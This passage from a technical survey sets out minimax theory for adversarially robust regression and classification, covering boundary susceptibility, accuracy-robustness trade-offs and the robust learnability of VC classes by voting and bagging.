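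More data can make an interpolating estimator worse, because more noisy responses fall within the adversary's reach. For the function $x+\cos(3x)$ and $r=0.1$, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples lowered the error of the local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised the error of the interpolating version, which uses singular weights, from 1.233 to 2.246.

The lower bound also applies to neural networks of any architecture whose squared training errors sum to at most a constant times $\sigma^2$. To see what happens as a network approaches such a fit, Peng and Yang trained one with three hidden layers to predict fuel consumption, using 300 of the 392 cars in the Auto MPG data set. With only weight and horsepower as inputs, both scaled to $[0,1]$, the ordinary test error rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, from 0.595 to 0.681. The error under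 an attack of radius 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The attacked error was lowest after 20 passes and the ordinary error after 30, so training should stop earlier if attacks are a concern. With seven inputs, the attacked error grew less sharply relative to the ordinary error. This agrees with the theory, although the additional inputs also carried more information about fuel consumption.

### Linear regression and adversarial training

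If the function is linear, the best response to an attack has an explicit form. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, consider $Y=X\cdot\theta_0+\xi$ with Gaussian inputs of mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and an attack of Euclidean length $r$. A predictor with coefficients $\theta$ errs by $X\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$ on a clean input. The adversary can increase the absolute error by $r\|\theta\|$, by pushing the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Squaring and averaging gives

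$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|_\Sigma^2+2c_0r\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_\Sigma\,\|\theta\|+r^2\|\theta\|^2,\qquad c_0=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80,$$

where $\|v\|_\Sigma^2=v^\top\Sigma v$. The minimiser is

$$\theta^*=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta_0,$$

the form that ridge regression produces, with a penalty $\lambda$ that depends on $r$, $\Sigma$ and $\theta_0$. Up to a first threshold for $r$ the best penalty is zero, and above a second threshold the best predictor is zero everywhere. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the thresholds are 0.80 and 1.25. At $r=1$ the best penalty is $\lambda=1$, which halves all the coefficients. With $\|\theta_0\|=1$, the adversarial error is then 0.90, whereas both the true coefficients and the zero predictor give 1.

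The learner can estimate $\theta_0$ by least squares and $\Sigma$ by the sample covariance, compute the penalty from these estimates, and insert everything into the formula. The result is ridge regression with a penalty tuned to the attack. If $\|\theta_0\|$ is at most $R$, its expected squared distance from the robust optimum $\theta^*$ has the order

$$(\sigma^2+R^2)\,\frac dn,$$

and Xing and colleagues prove that no estimator has a better rate over this class. The rate contains no perturbation term because it measures the distance to the robust optimum.

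The term with $R^2$ arises because the learner has to estimate $\Sigma$, the covariance of the inputs. Without noise, least squares recovers $\theta_0$ exactly from $d$ examples in general position, but $\theta^*$ also depends on $\Sigma$. With $n_1$ unlabelled inputs, the term falls to $R^2d/(n+n_1)$. If most coefficients are zero, the learner can also replace least squares with the lasso, which favours such solutions. In a simulation with 300 input variables, of which 10 mattered, 200 examples, a known covariance and $r=1$, the lasso lowered the adversarial error from 2.71 to 0.99, compared with a best attainable value of 0.78.

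None of these methods is adversarial training, the most common defence in practice. Peng and Yang leave open whether it attains the minimax rate for smooth functions. A linear model with a single input shows one difficulty. Let the true slope be 1, let the input and the noise both have variance 1, and let $r=0.5$. This radius is below the first threshold, so the best slope is still 1. Robust ERM compares the prediction at the altered input with the noisy recorded response, so it minimises the loss against an adversary who knows the noise. Even with unlimited data, it converges to a slope of about 0.52. The adversarial error, measured against the true function, is then 0.50 instead of 0.25. For small $r$ the error is about three times the optimum, so in this example robust ERM still has the right order in $r$.

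Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, proves that ordinary adversarial training of deep networks can fail to converge to the true function, for the same reason as before, because it changes the input without changing the response. The proposed correction smooths the responses, for instance by a nearest-neighbour or kernel method, and then compares the network's prediction at each altered input with the smoothed value. With suitable smoothing, the network attains the optimal sup-norm rate. By the decomposition above, its adversarial squared error is then also within logarithmic factors of the minimax rate. The theorem assumes that training finds the global minimum of the corrected loss, which gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee.

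## Classification with a smooth label probability when test inputs are attacked

When a regression function is smooth, a small attack on the input changes the correct answer only slightly. In classification, the predicted label either stays the same or flips, so the error an attack adds depends on how many inputs lie close to a point where the label changes. Zhang and colleagues determined the minimax rate for this classification problem in 2026.

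The assumptions about the $n$ clean training examples and the density of the inputs are the same as in regression, but the labels are now 0 or 1, and the label probability $\eta(x)=\mathbb P(Y=1\mid X=x)$ is $\beta$-smooth. The Bayes classifier $f^*$ predicts 1 where $\eta(x)\ge1/2$ and 0 elsewhere, and its error rate without an attack, $R^*$, is the benchmark. At test time the adversary, who knows the classifier $f$ and the true label, moves the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$. The loss is the adversarial excess risk $\mathcal E_r(f)=R_r(f)-R^*$, where $R_r(f)$ is the error rate of $f$ under this attack. When $r=0$, it is the ordinary excess risk $\mathcal E_0(f)$.

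### The margin condition

If $\eta(x)=0.7$, predicting 1 fails 30% of the time and predicting 0 fails 70% of the time. The wrong choice costs an extra 0.4, which is twice the distance of $\eta(x)$ from $1/2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathcal E_0(f)=2\,\mathbb E\Big[\big|\eta(X)-\tfrac12\big|\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\ne f^*(X)\}\Big].$$

Inputs with $\eta(x)$ near $1/2$ are the hardest to label correctly, but mistakes there cost little. The margin condition limits how common such inputs are:

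$$\mathbb P\big(|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le C\,t^{\alpha}\quad\text{for all }t>0.$$

A larger margin exponent $\alpha$ means fewer ambiguous inputs. Suppose the furnace voltage is uniform on an interval and the probability of overheating, $\eta$, rises through $1/2$ with a constant slope. The share of voltages with $\eta$ within $t$ of $1/2$ is then proportional to $t$, so $\alpha=1$. If $\eta$ flattens at the crossing like a cubic, $\alpha=1/3$, and if it crosses as steeply as a square root, $\alpha=2$.

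Smoothness limits $\alpha$ to at most $1/\beta$ when $\beta\le1$, because a function that crosses $1/2$ stays within order $s^\beta$ of $1/2$ up to a distance $s$ from the crossing. When $\beta\ge1$, $\alpha$ is at most 1. If $\alpha$ were larger, $\eta$ could not cross $1/2$ inside the cube, so one label would be best everywhere and an attack could do no harm.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) derived the minimax rate without an attack, $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}$, in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*. A plug-in classifier estimates $\eta$ and predicts 1 where the estimate exceeds $1/2$. Its estimation error is of order $\delta=n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which can change the prediction only where $\eta$ is within about $\delta$ of $1/2$. Such inputs have a probability of order $\delta^\alpha$, and misclassifying one adds at most order $\delta$ to the excess risk, so the total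 excess risk is of order $\delta^{1+\alpha}$. Their result refuted a conjecture that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than ERM.

### Boundary susceptibility

The boundary susceptibility probability of a classifier is the chance that an input lies within $r$ of a change in the predicted label:

$$B_r(f)=\mathbb P\big(f(x')\ne f(X)\text{ for some }x'\text{ within }r\text{ of }X\big).$$

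For every classifier, every distribution and every radius, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)\big]\ \le\ \mathcal E_r(f)\ \le\ \mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

The proof looks at one input $x$ at a time. Let $\Delta=|\eta(x)-1/2|$, so that the Bayes classifier errs at $x$ with probability $1/2-\Delta$.

If $f$ predicts the same label everywhere within $r$ of $x$, the attack has no effect. The excess error at $x$ is 0 if that label agrees with $f^*$ and $2\Delta$ otherwise. The input contributes the same amount to $\mathcal E_0(f)$ and nothing to $B_r(f)$, so both inequalities hold at $x$.

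If $f$ predicts both labels within $r$ of $x$, the adversary can always force an error, so the excess error is $1-(1/2-\Delta)=1/2+\Delta$. The input contributes 1 to the sum $\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)$ if $f(x)=f^*(x)$, and $1+2\Delta$ otherwise. Because $\Delta$ is at most $1/2$, the excess $1/2+\Delta$ is at least half of this contribution and at most all of it in both cases. Averaging over $x$ completes the proof.

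In the earlier furnace example with Gaussian readings around $-2$ and $+2$, the threshold 0 has no ordinary excess risk. With $r=1$, 15.7% of readings lie within distance 1 of the threshold, and the adversarial excess is 13.6 percentage points. The classifier gets the other 2.1% of readings wrong even without an attack.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) had already split the robust error exactly into the ordinary error and a boundary error, and they built the training method TRADES on this split. Their boundary error, 13.6% in this example, counts only correctly classified inputs near the boundary. $B_r(f)$ counts all inputs near the boundary, which makes the split inexact, but it depends only on where the inputs fall and where the predicted label changes. A theorist can therefore bound it without reference to the true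 labels.

### The rate

For $\alpha\beta\le d$ and $\alpha\min(1,\beta)\le1$, the minimax adversarial excess risk has the rate

$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}+\psi(r),\qquad
\psi(r)=\begin{cases} r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}} & \text{if }\alpha\beta<1,\\[2pt] r\log(e/r) & \text{if }\alpha\beta=1\text{ and }\beta>1,\\[2pt] r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the rate of Audibert and Tsybakov. The perturbation term $\psi(r)$ takes the following values at $r=0.01$, ignoring constants.

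| $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha\beta$ | Perturbation term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $r^{1/2}$ | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | $r^{2/3}$ | 0.046 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $r^{3/4}$ | 0.032 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | $r\log(e/r)$ | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $r$ | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | $r$ | 0.01 |

One would expect a linear term from a single well-behaved decision boundary, since the inputs within $r$ of it form a band whose probability is proportional to $r$. When $\alpha\beta<1$, the assumptions also allow problems in which the best label changes back and forth many times, and the probabilities of the bands add up.

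For $\alpha\beta<1$, the two terms are equal at the critical radius $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}$, which does not depend on $\alpha$. With a million examples and a Lipschitz label probability, this radius is 0.0001 for one input variable and 0.1 for ten. The corresponding radii in regression are 0.01 and 0.32, so classification is sensitive to smaller attacks than regression is.

### Alternating labels

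The lower bound for the perturbation term comes from a label probability that wobbles around $1/2$. Consider a short interval in which $\eta$ exceeds $1/2$ by about $h^\beta$ on one stretch of length $h$ and falls below it by as much on another. A classifier has two options. If it ignores the alternation and predicts one label throughout, it is wrong on one of the stretches, which costs about $h^\beta\cdot h=h^{\beta+1}$ in ordinary excess risk. If it follows the alternation, its prediction changes somewhere in the interval, and inputs over a length of order $r$ become attackable. The interval therefore costs at least the order of

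$$\min\big(h^{\beta+1},\,r\big).$$

The most harmful width is $h=r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, at which both options cost $r$. Wider alternations cost no more each, and fewer of them fit. The margin condition limits the number $M$ of such intervals, because together they have length of order $Mh$ and $\eta$ is within about $h^\beta$ of $1/2$ on all of them. Thus $Mh$ can be at most of order $h^{\alpha\beta}$, which allows $M=h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ intervals. The total cost is

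$$Mr=r\cdot r^{\frac{\alpha\beta-1}{\beta+1}}=r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}.$$

For example, let $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $r=0.0001$. The worst label probability $\eta$ has about ten alternations of width 0.01, where it deviates from $1/2$ by about 0.01. Each alternation adds about 0.0001 to the risk, so the attack adds about 0.001 in total, ten times as much as it would with a single boundary.

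At $\alpha\beta=1$, $\eta$ can have only a bounded number of alternations of any one width. When $\beta>1$, it can have one alternation at each of the widths $1/8$, $1/16$, $1/32$ and so on. Each alternation whose width $h$ satisfies $h^{\beta+1}\ge r$ contributes a term of order $r$, and the number of such widths grows like $\log(1/r)$, which explains the logarithm. For $\beta\le1$ the same pattern would violate the margin condition, because $\eta$ would stay close to $1/2$ over too long an interval around each crossing.

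As in regression, the argument holds even for a learner who knows the distribution, so more examples reduce only the first term of the rate. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case gap between the robust and the ordinary benchmark is of order $\psi(r)$. The rate is only an upper bound on the gap between a learner and the robust benchmark, so the theorem does not show how quickly a learner approaches that benchmark.

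### Attacks that ignore the true label

Under a weaker attack, the cost is much lower. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, study classifiers that take a vote among the $k$ nearest training examples. In their main model, chance moves each test input by a distance $r$ in a random direction. They also consider an adversary who moves an input with $\eta(x)>1/2$ to the point within reach where $\eta$ is lowest, and any other input to the point where it is highest. This adversary uses neither the fitted classifier nor the label that was actually drawn. For $\beta\le1$, the minimax rate in their setting is the larger of

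$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}\quad\text{and}\quad r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}.$$

The exponent of $r$ is $\beta+1$ times as large as in the worst case. At $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $r=0.01$, the perturbation term is therefore 0.001 instead of 0.032.

At an input with $\eta(x)=1/2$, every classifier errs half the time. An adversary who does not know the label can flip the prediction, but the new prediction is also wrong half the time, so the error rate does not change. An adversary who knows the label can always force the wrong prediction, which raises the error rate to 1. Near the boundary, an adversary who does not know the label can raise the error probability at each input by only about $r^\beta$, compared with about $1/2$ for one who knows it.

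For smoother problems with a regular boundary, Xing and colleagues find a perturbation term of order $r^2$ under both their attacks. Their formulas imply that this term is $2d$ times as large for the targeted attack as for the random displacement, which runs mostly parallel to the boundary when $d$ is large. As a defence, they also tested displacing the training inputs at random in the same way. For small $r$, this does not reduce the excess risk even by a constant factor, including at some radii where the perturbation already dominates the error.

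### Different smoothness in different directions

A label probability may be smooth in some inputs and rough in others. Let $\beta_j$ be the smoothness along coordinate $j$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean

$$\bar\beta=\frac{d}{1/\beta_1+\dots+1/\beta_d},$$

which takes the place of $\beta$ in the formula. The perturbation term depends only on the smallest $\beta_j$. The following values are for two inputs, $\alpha=1/2$, a million examples and $r=0.0001$, without constants.

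| $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Statistical term | Perturbation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Making the second direction smoother helps the learner estimate $\eta$, because the learner can average over longer distances in that direction. It does not help against the attack, because the adversary can still push inputs along the rough direction, where the labels may alternate. The lower bound uses a label probability that depends only on the roughest coordinate. As a result, the critical radius falls from 0.001 in the first row to 0.0001 in the second, so smaller attacks affect the problem where $\eta$ is estimated better.

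### A classifier that attains the rate

Like the regression estimator of Peng and Yang, the rate-optimal classifier fits a polynomial by least squares in each cell of the cube. It predicts 1 where the polynomial is at least $1/2$. With equal smoothness in all directions, the cell width is of order

$$h=\max\big(n^{-\frac1{2\beta+d}},\ r^{\frac1{\beta+1}}\big).$$

For regression, $h\ge r$ is enough. For $r=0.0001$ and $\beta=1$, the classifier needs cells at least 0.01 wide, a hundred times the attack radius.

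A short calculation for $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$ explains the larger width. Once the estimation error is below $h^\beta$, the predicted label changes only in cells where $\eta$ comes within about $h^\beta$ of $1/2$. By the margin condition, there are at most about $h^{\alpha\beta-d}$ such cells. In each, the boundary is the set where a low-degree polynomial equals $1/2$, so its area is at most of order $h^{d-1}$ and the band of attackable inputs around it has volume at most of order $rh^{d-1}$. The total susceptibility is therefore at most of order $rh^{\alpha\beta-1}$, which falls as the cells widen. Wider cells also blur the estimate of $\eta$, which adds ordinary excess risk of order $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$. The two terms are equal at $h=r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, the same width as that of the most harmful alternations, so the classifier smooths over narrower alternations, where following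 them would increase susceptibility by more than it reduced ordinary excess risk.

This choice of $h$ requires knowing the smoothness. An adaptive version avoids this by setting aside about $n/\log n$ examples for validation. It fits the classifier on the rest for every combination of cell widths $1,\frac12,\frac14,\dots$ in the $d$ directions, excluding widths below $r$ and cells too small for the sample. It then selects the combination with the lowest worst-case error on the validation examples. With $d=2$ and a million examples, there are about 200 combinations when $r$ is tiny, so the selection adds little error. If $\alpha\bar\beta<d$, the adaptive classifier attains the minimax rate without an extra logarithmic factor. The learner need not know $\alpha$ or the smoothness but must know $r$, which the adaptive regression method does not require.

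The fitting step is therefore ordinary least squares, and robust ERM is used only to choose among a short list of fitted classifiers. To make the result less dependent on a single random split, Zhang and colleagues repeat the procedure on several splits and combine the selected classifiers by vote. They call this method ALPHA.

### Simulations and breast-cancer data

In a simulation with one input and 400 examples, Zhang and colleagues compared a classifier selected on attacked validation data with one selected on clean validation data. The advantage of selecting on attacked data grew with the attack radius. The ordinary excess risk of the classifier selected on attacked data rose only modestly, while the susceptibility of the one selected on clean data rose sharply. In another simulation, $\eta$ was rough in one input and linear in the other. Using a separate cell width for each input gave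 clearly lower adversarial risk than using a common width when the attack radius was small, but hardly helped when it was large.

They also compared ALPHA with two nearest-neighbour methods and with neural networks trained in two ways, by TRADES and by adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the worst perturbation in several small gradient steps. With two inputs and 200 to 600 simulated examples, ALPHA had the lowest adversarial risk at small and moderate radii and was competitive at larger ones. The label probability in that test was a rough wave in one direction, which suits a method with separate cell widths.

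The Wisconsin breast-cancer data contain 569 cases, 357 benign and 212 malignant. The classifiers predicted the diagnosis from three measurements of cell nuclei in digitised images. Zhang and colleagues rescaled these measurements to $[0,1]$ by rank, trained every method for an attack of radius 0.08, and tested it at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. The table gives the test errors averaged over these radii and over 100 random splits of the data.

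| Method | Mean test error |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 |
| adversarial training with PGD | 0.0679 |
| TRADES | 0.0701 |
| nearest neighbours after pruning | 0.0892 |
| robust nearest neighbour | 0.0961 |

The standard errors are about 0.002. ALPHA's lead over adversarial training comes mainly from the larger radii and amounts to half a case in a test set of 114. With three input variables, local fits have enough neighbours. Raw images have thousands, and the statistical term in the rate gives no reason to expect the same for them.

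### What ordinary accuracy costs in robustness

Wider cells lower the susceptibility but raise the ordinary excess risk, so requiring ordinary accuracy may increase the loss under attack. Zhang and colleagues quantify this trade-off for $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$. They consider only learners whose ordinary excess risk is at most $\tau$ for every distribution in the class, and study the smallest worst-case adversarial excess these learners can achieve. Here $\tau$ must be at least a constant times the ordinary minimax rate, because otherwise no learner satisfies the constraint for large $n$. The statistical term does not change, and the perturbation term becomes the following, with values for $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $r=0.001$.

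| Permitted ordinary excess | Perturbation term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| tight: $\tau\le r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$, here 0.00003 | $r^{\alpha\beta}$ | 0.032 |
| moderate: between the two limits | $r\,\tau^{-\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{\beta(1+\alpha)}}$ | 0.010 at $\tau=0.001$ |
| loose: $\tau>r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}$, here 0.0056 | $r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}$ | 0.0056 |

The formulas again follow from the cell width $h$. Ordinary excess risk is of order $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$, so it stays below $\tau$ only if $h$ is at most about $\tau^{1/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$. Inserting this width into the susceptibility $rh^{\alpha\beta-1}$ gives the formula for moderate $\tau$. If $\tau$ is so small that the cells must be narrower than $r$, the bands around neighbouring boundaries overlap and the susceptibility stops growing. The attackable inputs are then roughly those with $\eta$ within $r^\beta$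 of $1/2$, which have probability of order $r^{\alpha\beta}$. If $\tau$ is large, the learner can use the width that is best against the attack, and the constraint has no effect.

Consider one input variable with $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and an attack that shrinks as $r=n^{-1/2}$. The ordinary minimax rate is also $n^{-1/2}$. Without a constraint, the adversarial excess risk is of order

$$n^{-1/2}+r^{3/4}=n^{-1/2}+n^{-3/8},$$

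which is of order $n^{-3/8}$. If the learner must also attain the ordinary rate, $\tau$ is a constant times $n^{-1/2}$. This is the moderate case, and the perturbation term is

$$r\,\tau^{-1/3}=n^{-1/2}\cdot n^{1/6}=n^{-1/3}.$$

The constraint increases the adversarial excess risk by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$. With a million examples and ignoring constants, the adversarial excess rises from 0.0056 to 0.010, a factor of about 1.8. In return, the bound on the ordinary excess falls from 0.0056 to 0.001. With a trillion examples, the factor for the adversarial excess would be about 3.2.

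The same conflict arises whenever the radius shrinks to zero but stays well above the critical radius, so no learner can attain both minimax rates over the whole class. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, Zhang and colleagues tightened the limit on ordinary excess risk from 0.10 to 0.02. As predicted, the adversarial excess risk stayed level, then rose, then levelled off.

The theorem describes the worst distribution for each radius $r$, with alternations whose width depends on $r$. As $\alpha\beta$ approaches 1, fewer alternations fit, all three perturbation terms approach $r$, and the difference in rates disappears.

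### Distributions with a built-in conflict

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict for a single distribution. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with labels $\pm1$. One strong feature equals the label with probability $0.95$ and its opposite otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normal with variance 1 and mean $3/\sqrt d$ times the label. The sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by $6/\sqrt d$ can reverse the weak features' means, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that relies on their average to below 1%. For large $d$, this shift is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

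Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta=19\,\delta.$$

An ordinary accuracy of 99% thus limits robust accuracy to 19%, and one of 96% limits it to 76%. To be right more than 95% of the time on clean data, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. This is usually correct on clean data, but the adversary can create the same disagreement by reversing the weak features when the strong feature is right, and the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The limit applies to every classifier, so more data do not help.

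Unequal class sizes can have a similar effect. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, consider Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and unit noise in every direction, where a fraction $\pi$ of examples is positive. For a Euclidean attack with $r<\|\mu\|$, the best robust classifier predicts the positive class when the input's component along $\mu$ exceeds

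$$\frac{\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}{2(\|\mu\|-r)}.$$

If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is 0 for every $r$, so the same classifier is best with and without the attack. Otherwise, the attack moves the best threshold towards the smaller class. This protects the larger class, which has more members near the boundary.

With $\|\mu\|=1$, $\pi=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, the threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39, with the following error rates.

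| Threshold | No attack | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69, best without an attack | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 1.39, best under attack | 13.7% | 18.6% |

Under attack, the ordinary Bayes classifier has a higher error than the 20% from always predicting the larger class. A more flexible model would not help, because Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier there is a linear one at least as good on both measures. Their proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by $r$ in every direction.

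### Distributions without a conflict

A single classifier can be both accurate and robust if a gap separates the classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) assumes that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearest possible input then makes no errors, even under attack. An attack moves an input at most $r$ from its own class, so by the triangle inequality the input is still at least $r$ from every other class.

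Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments typically have a radius of 0.031. For MNIST the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. The other two datasets, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet, also had sufficient gaps once a few duplicate or very noisy images were set aside. These distances come from finite samples, and unseen images may lie closer together. The theorem also shows that a good classifier exists, but not that a learner can find it from the available data. It does not contradict the rate of Zhang and colleagues, who assume a positive density everywhere in the cube and so rule out empty gaps between classes.

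When classes overlap, accuracy with and without an attack need not conflict if the data have few underlying dimensions. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) considers inputs with $d$ coordinates that depend on only $k$ hidden variables, for instance through a linear map $x=Wz$ with $z$ Gaussian in each class. If the map spreads the hidden variables evenly and every coordinate of $x$ keeps the same variance, it stretches distances by $\sqrt{d/k}$. An attack of Euclidean length $r$ can therefore change the hidden variables by at most $r\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.1 when $d=300$, $k=3$ and $r=1$. As $d/k$ grows, the ordinary Bayes classifier's error under attack approaches its error without one, so the classifier becomes nearly optimal in both settings.

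The gap between robust and ordinary error does not vanish for every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier that uses only one coordinate of $x$ remains vulnerable however large $d$ is. But a learner does not need to know the hidden structure. For linear maps, the gap also vanishes for robust ERM over linear classifiers. The type of attack matters more. If the adversary can move each coordinate by $r$, its Euclidean reach grows with $\sqrt d$, which cancels the stretching. Their theorem then requires $r\sqrt k$ to tend to zero, and adding coordinates does not reduce $r\sqrt k$.

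For a fixed distribution with a regular boundary, the conflict is mild. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier. The classifier may take any form, and $\eta$ is assumed to pass through $1/2$ at a nonzero rate. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most order $r$ apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most order $\sqrt r$ if it may have corners. Neither exponent depends on the dimension $d$, unlike the exponent in an earlier bound of order $r^{1/(d+2)}$.

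Moving a boundary by a distance $s$ mislabels a band of width $s$, in which $\eta$ is within order $s$ of $1/2$, so ordinary risk rises by only order $s^2$. For a smooth boundary, the optimally robust classifier therefore loses order $r^2$ in ordinary accuracy, far less than the order $r\,$ by which the attack raises the error. The thresholds of Dobriban and colleagues are an example, since they move in proportion to $r$ when $r$ is small. To learn such a boundary from data, the finite-sample guarantee of Morris and colleagues needs at least about $r^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For $r=0.1$, this is between a thousand and a million examples with two inputs, and at least $10^{15}$ with ten.

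## General hypothesis classes, where minimising worst-case training loss can fail

Without an attack, ERM learns every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension $v$, whatever the distribution. Dohmatob's result showed that robust ERM does the same for linear classifiers under norm-bounded attacks. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a class with $v=1$ on which robust ERM fails at every sample size.

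A proper learner, such as ERM or robust ERM, must output a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output any predictor, such as a vote among several members. As before, the adversary can move each test input to any point of an attack set, often a ball of radius $r$. The benchmark is the lowest worst-case risk within the class, so the bounds below lack the perturbation terms that appear under smoothness assumptions.

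### A class that defeats every proper learner

Take $3n$ inputs so far apart that their balls of radius $r$ do not overlap. For each $n$-element subset $T$ of these inputs, let the class contain a rule $h_T$ that predicts $+$ everywhere except at $n$ isolated weak points, one in the ball around each input in $T$. No two rules share a weak point.

This class has $v=1$. At most one rule predicts $-$ at any given point, but labelling two points in all four ways would require two rules that predict $-$ at the first point, one predicting $-$ at the second and the other predicting $+$.

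Now let the distribution be uniform over $2n$ of the inputs, all with the label $+$. The rule whose weak points surround the $n$ unused inputs has a robust error of zero. The learner sees $n$ examples and must choose a rule, and each rule is vulnerable at $n$ inputs. Robust ERM chooses a rule that is vulnerable only at unseen inputs, so its worst-case training loss is zero. However, at least half of the unseen inputs are in use, and the learner cannot tell which. On average over the possible distributions, the chosen rule is therefore vulnerable at at least $n/2$ of the $2n$ inputs in use, which gives a robust error of at least $1/4$. Other proper learners do no better, since every input they have seen is certain to be in use.

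With $n=100$, the class has more than $10^{81}$ rules. All of them have zero ordinary error, because the data never contain a weak point. The failure therefore requires an adversary who moves inputs. If the test distribution only reweights the training distribution, plain ERM is enough.

An improper learner can predict $+$ everywhere. It can find this predictor without knowing how the class was built, because a majority vote of any three different rules predicts $+$ at every point.

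A large enough sample from any one of these distributions reveals all the inputs in use. To make proper learners fail at every sample size with a single class, Montasser and colleagues place one such construction for each sample size $n$ in its own region and make each rule fail on the inputs of every region but its own. For each $n$, every proper learner has some distribution on which its robust error exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$, although a perfectly robust rule exists.

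The usual VC argument fails here because it counts the labellings that a class can produce on the training inputs, while robust ERM depends on the number of patterns of robust success and failure. If the class has one rule for every subset of the $m$ inputs, not just for subsets of a fixed size, all $2^m$ patterns occur even though $v$ is still 1.

### Votes among robust rules

The same 2019 paper proves that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every attack. The learner runs robust ERM on all small subsets of the training data, each with a number of examples proportional to $v$. It then combines the resulting rules by boosting over all attacked versions of the training inputs, repeatedly increasing the weight of those that the current vote misclassifies. For any weighting, ordinary VC theory guarantees that some rule is correct on more than two thirds of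 the weight. The final vote is correct on every attacked training input.

If some rule in the class withstands every attack, this learner reaches a robust error of $\tau$, at a fixed level of confidence, with

$$O\Big(\frac{v\,v^*}{\tau}\log\frac{v\,v^*}{\tau}\Big)$$

examples. The dual VC dimension $v^*$ exchanges the roles of rules and points. It is the largest number of rules for which every combination of their answers occurs at some point. For linear classifiers $v^*$ is of the same order as $v$, but in general it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$. At $v=10$ that is 2,047, so the bound can be thousands of times the $v/\tau$ of ordinary learning.

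Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently removed the factor $v^*$, showing that on the order of $v/\tau$ examples suffice. When no rule in the class is perfect, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain $v/\tau^2$, while Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Both methods are forms of bagging, which trains the same learner on many random parts of the data and takes a vote.

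Voting helps because the adversary must find one point at which half of the rules fail, rather than a point at which a single rule fails. In the counterexample, robust ERM usually returns different rules on different subsamples, and these rules fail at different points. If it returns the same rule on most subsamples, that rule also fits many examples it was not trained on, which is good evidence that it is robust.

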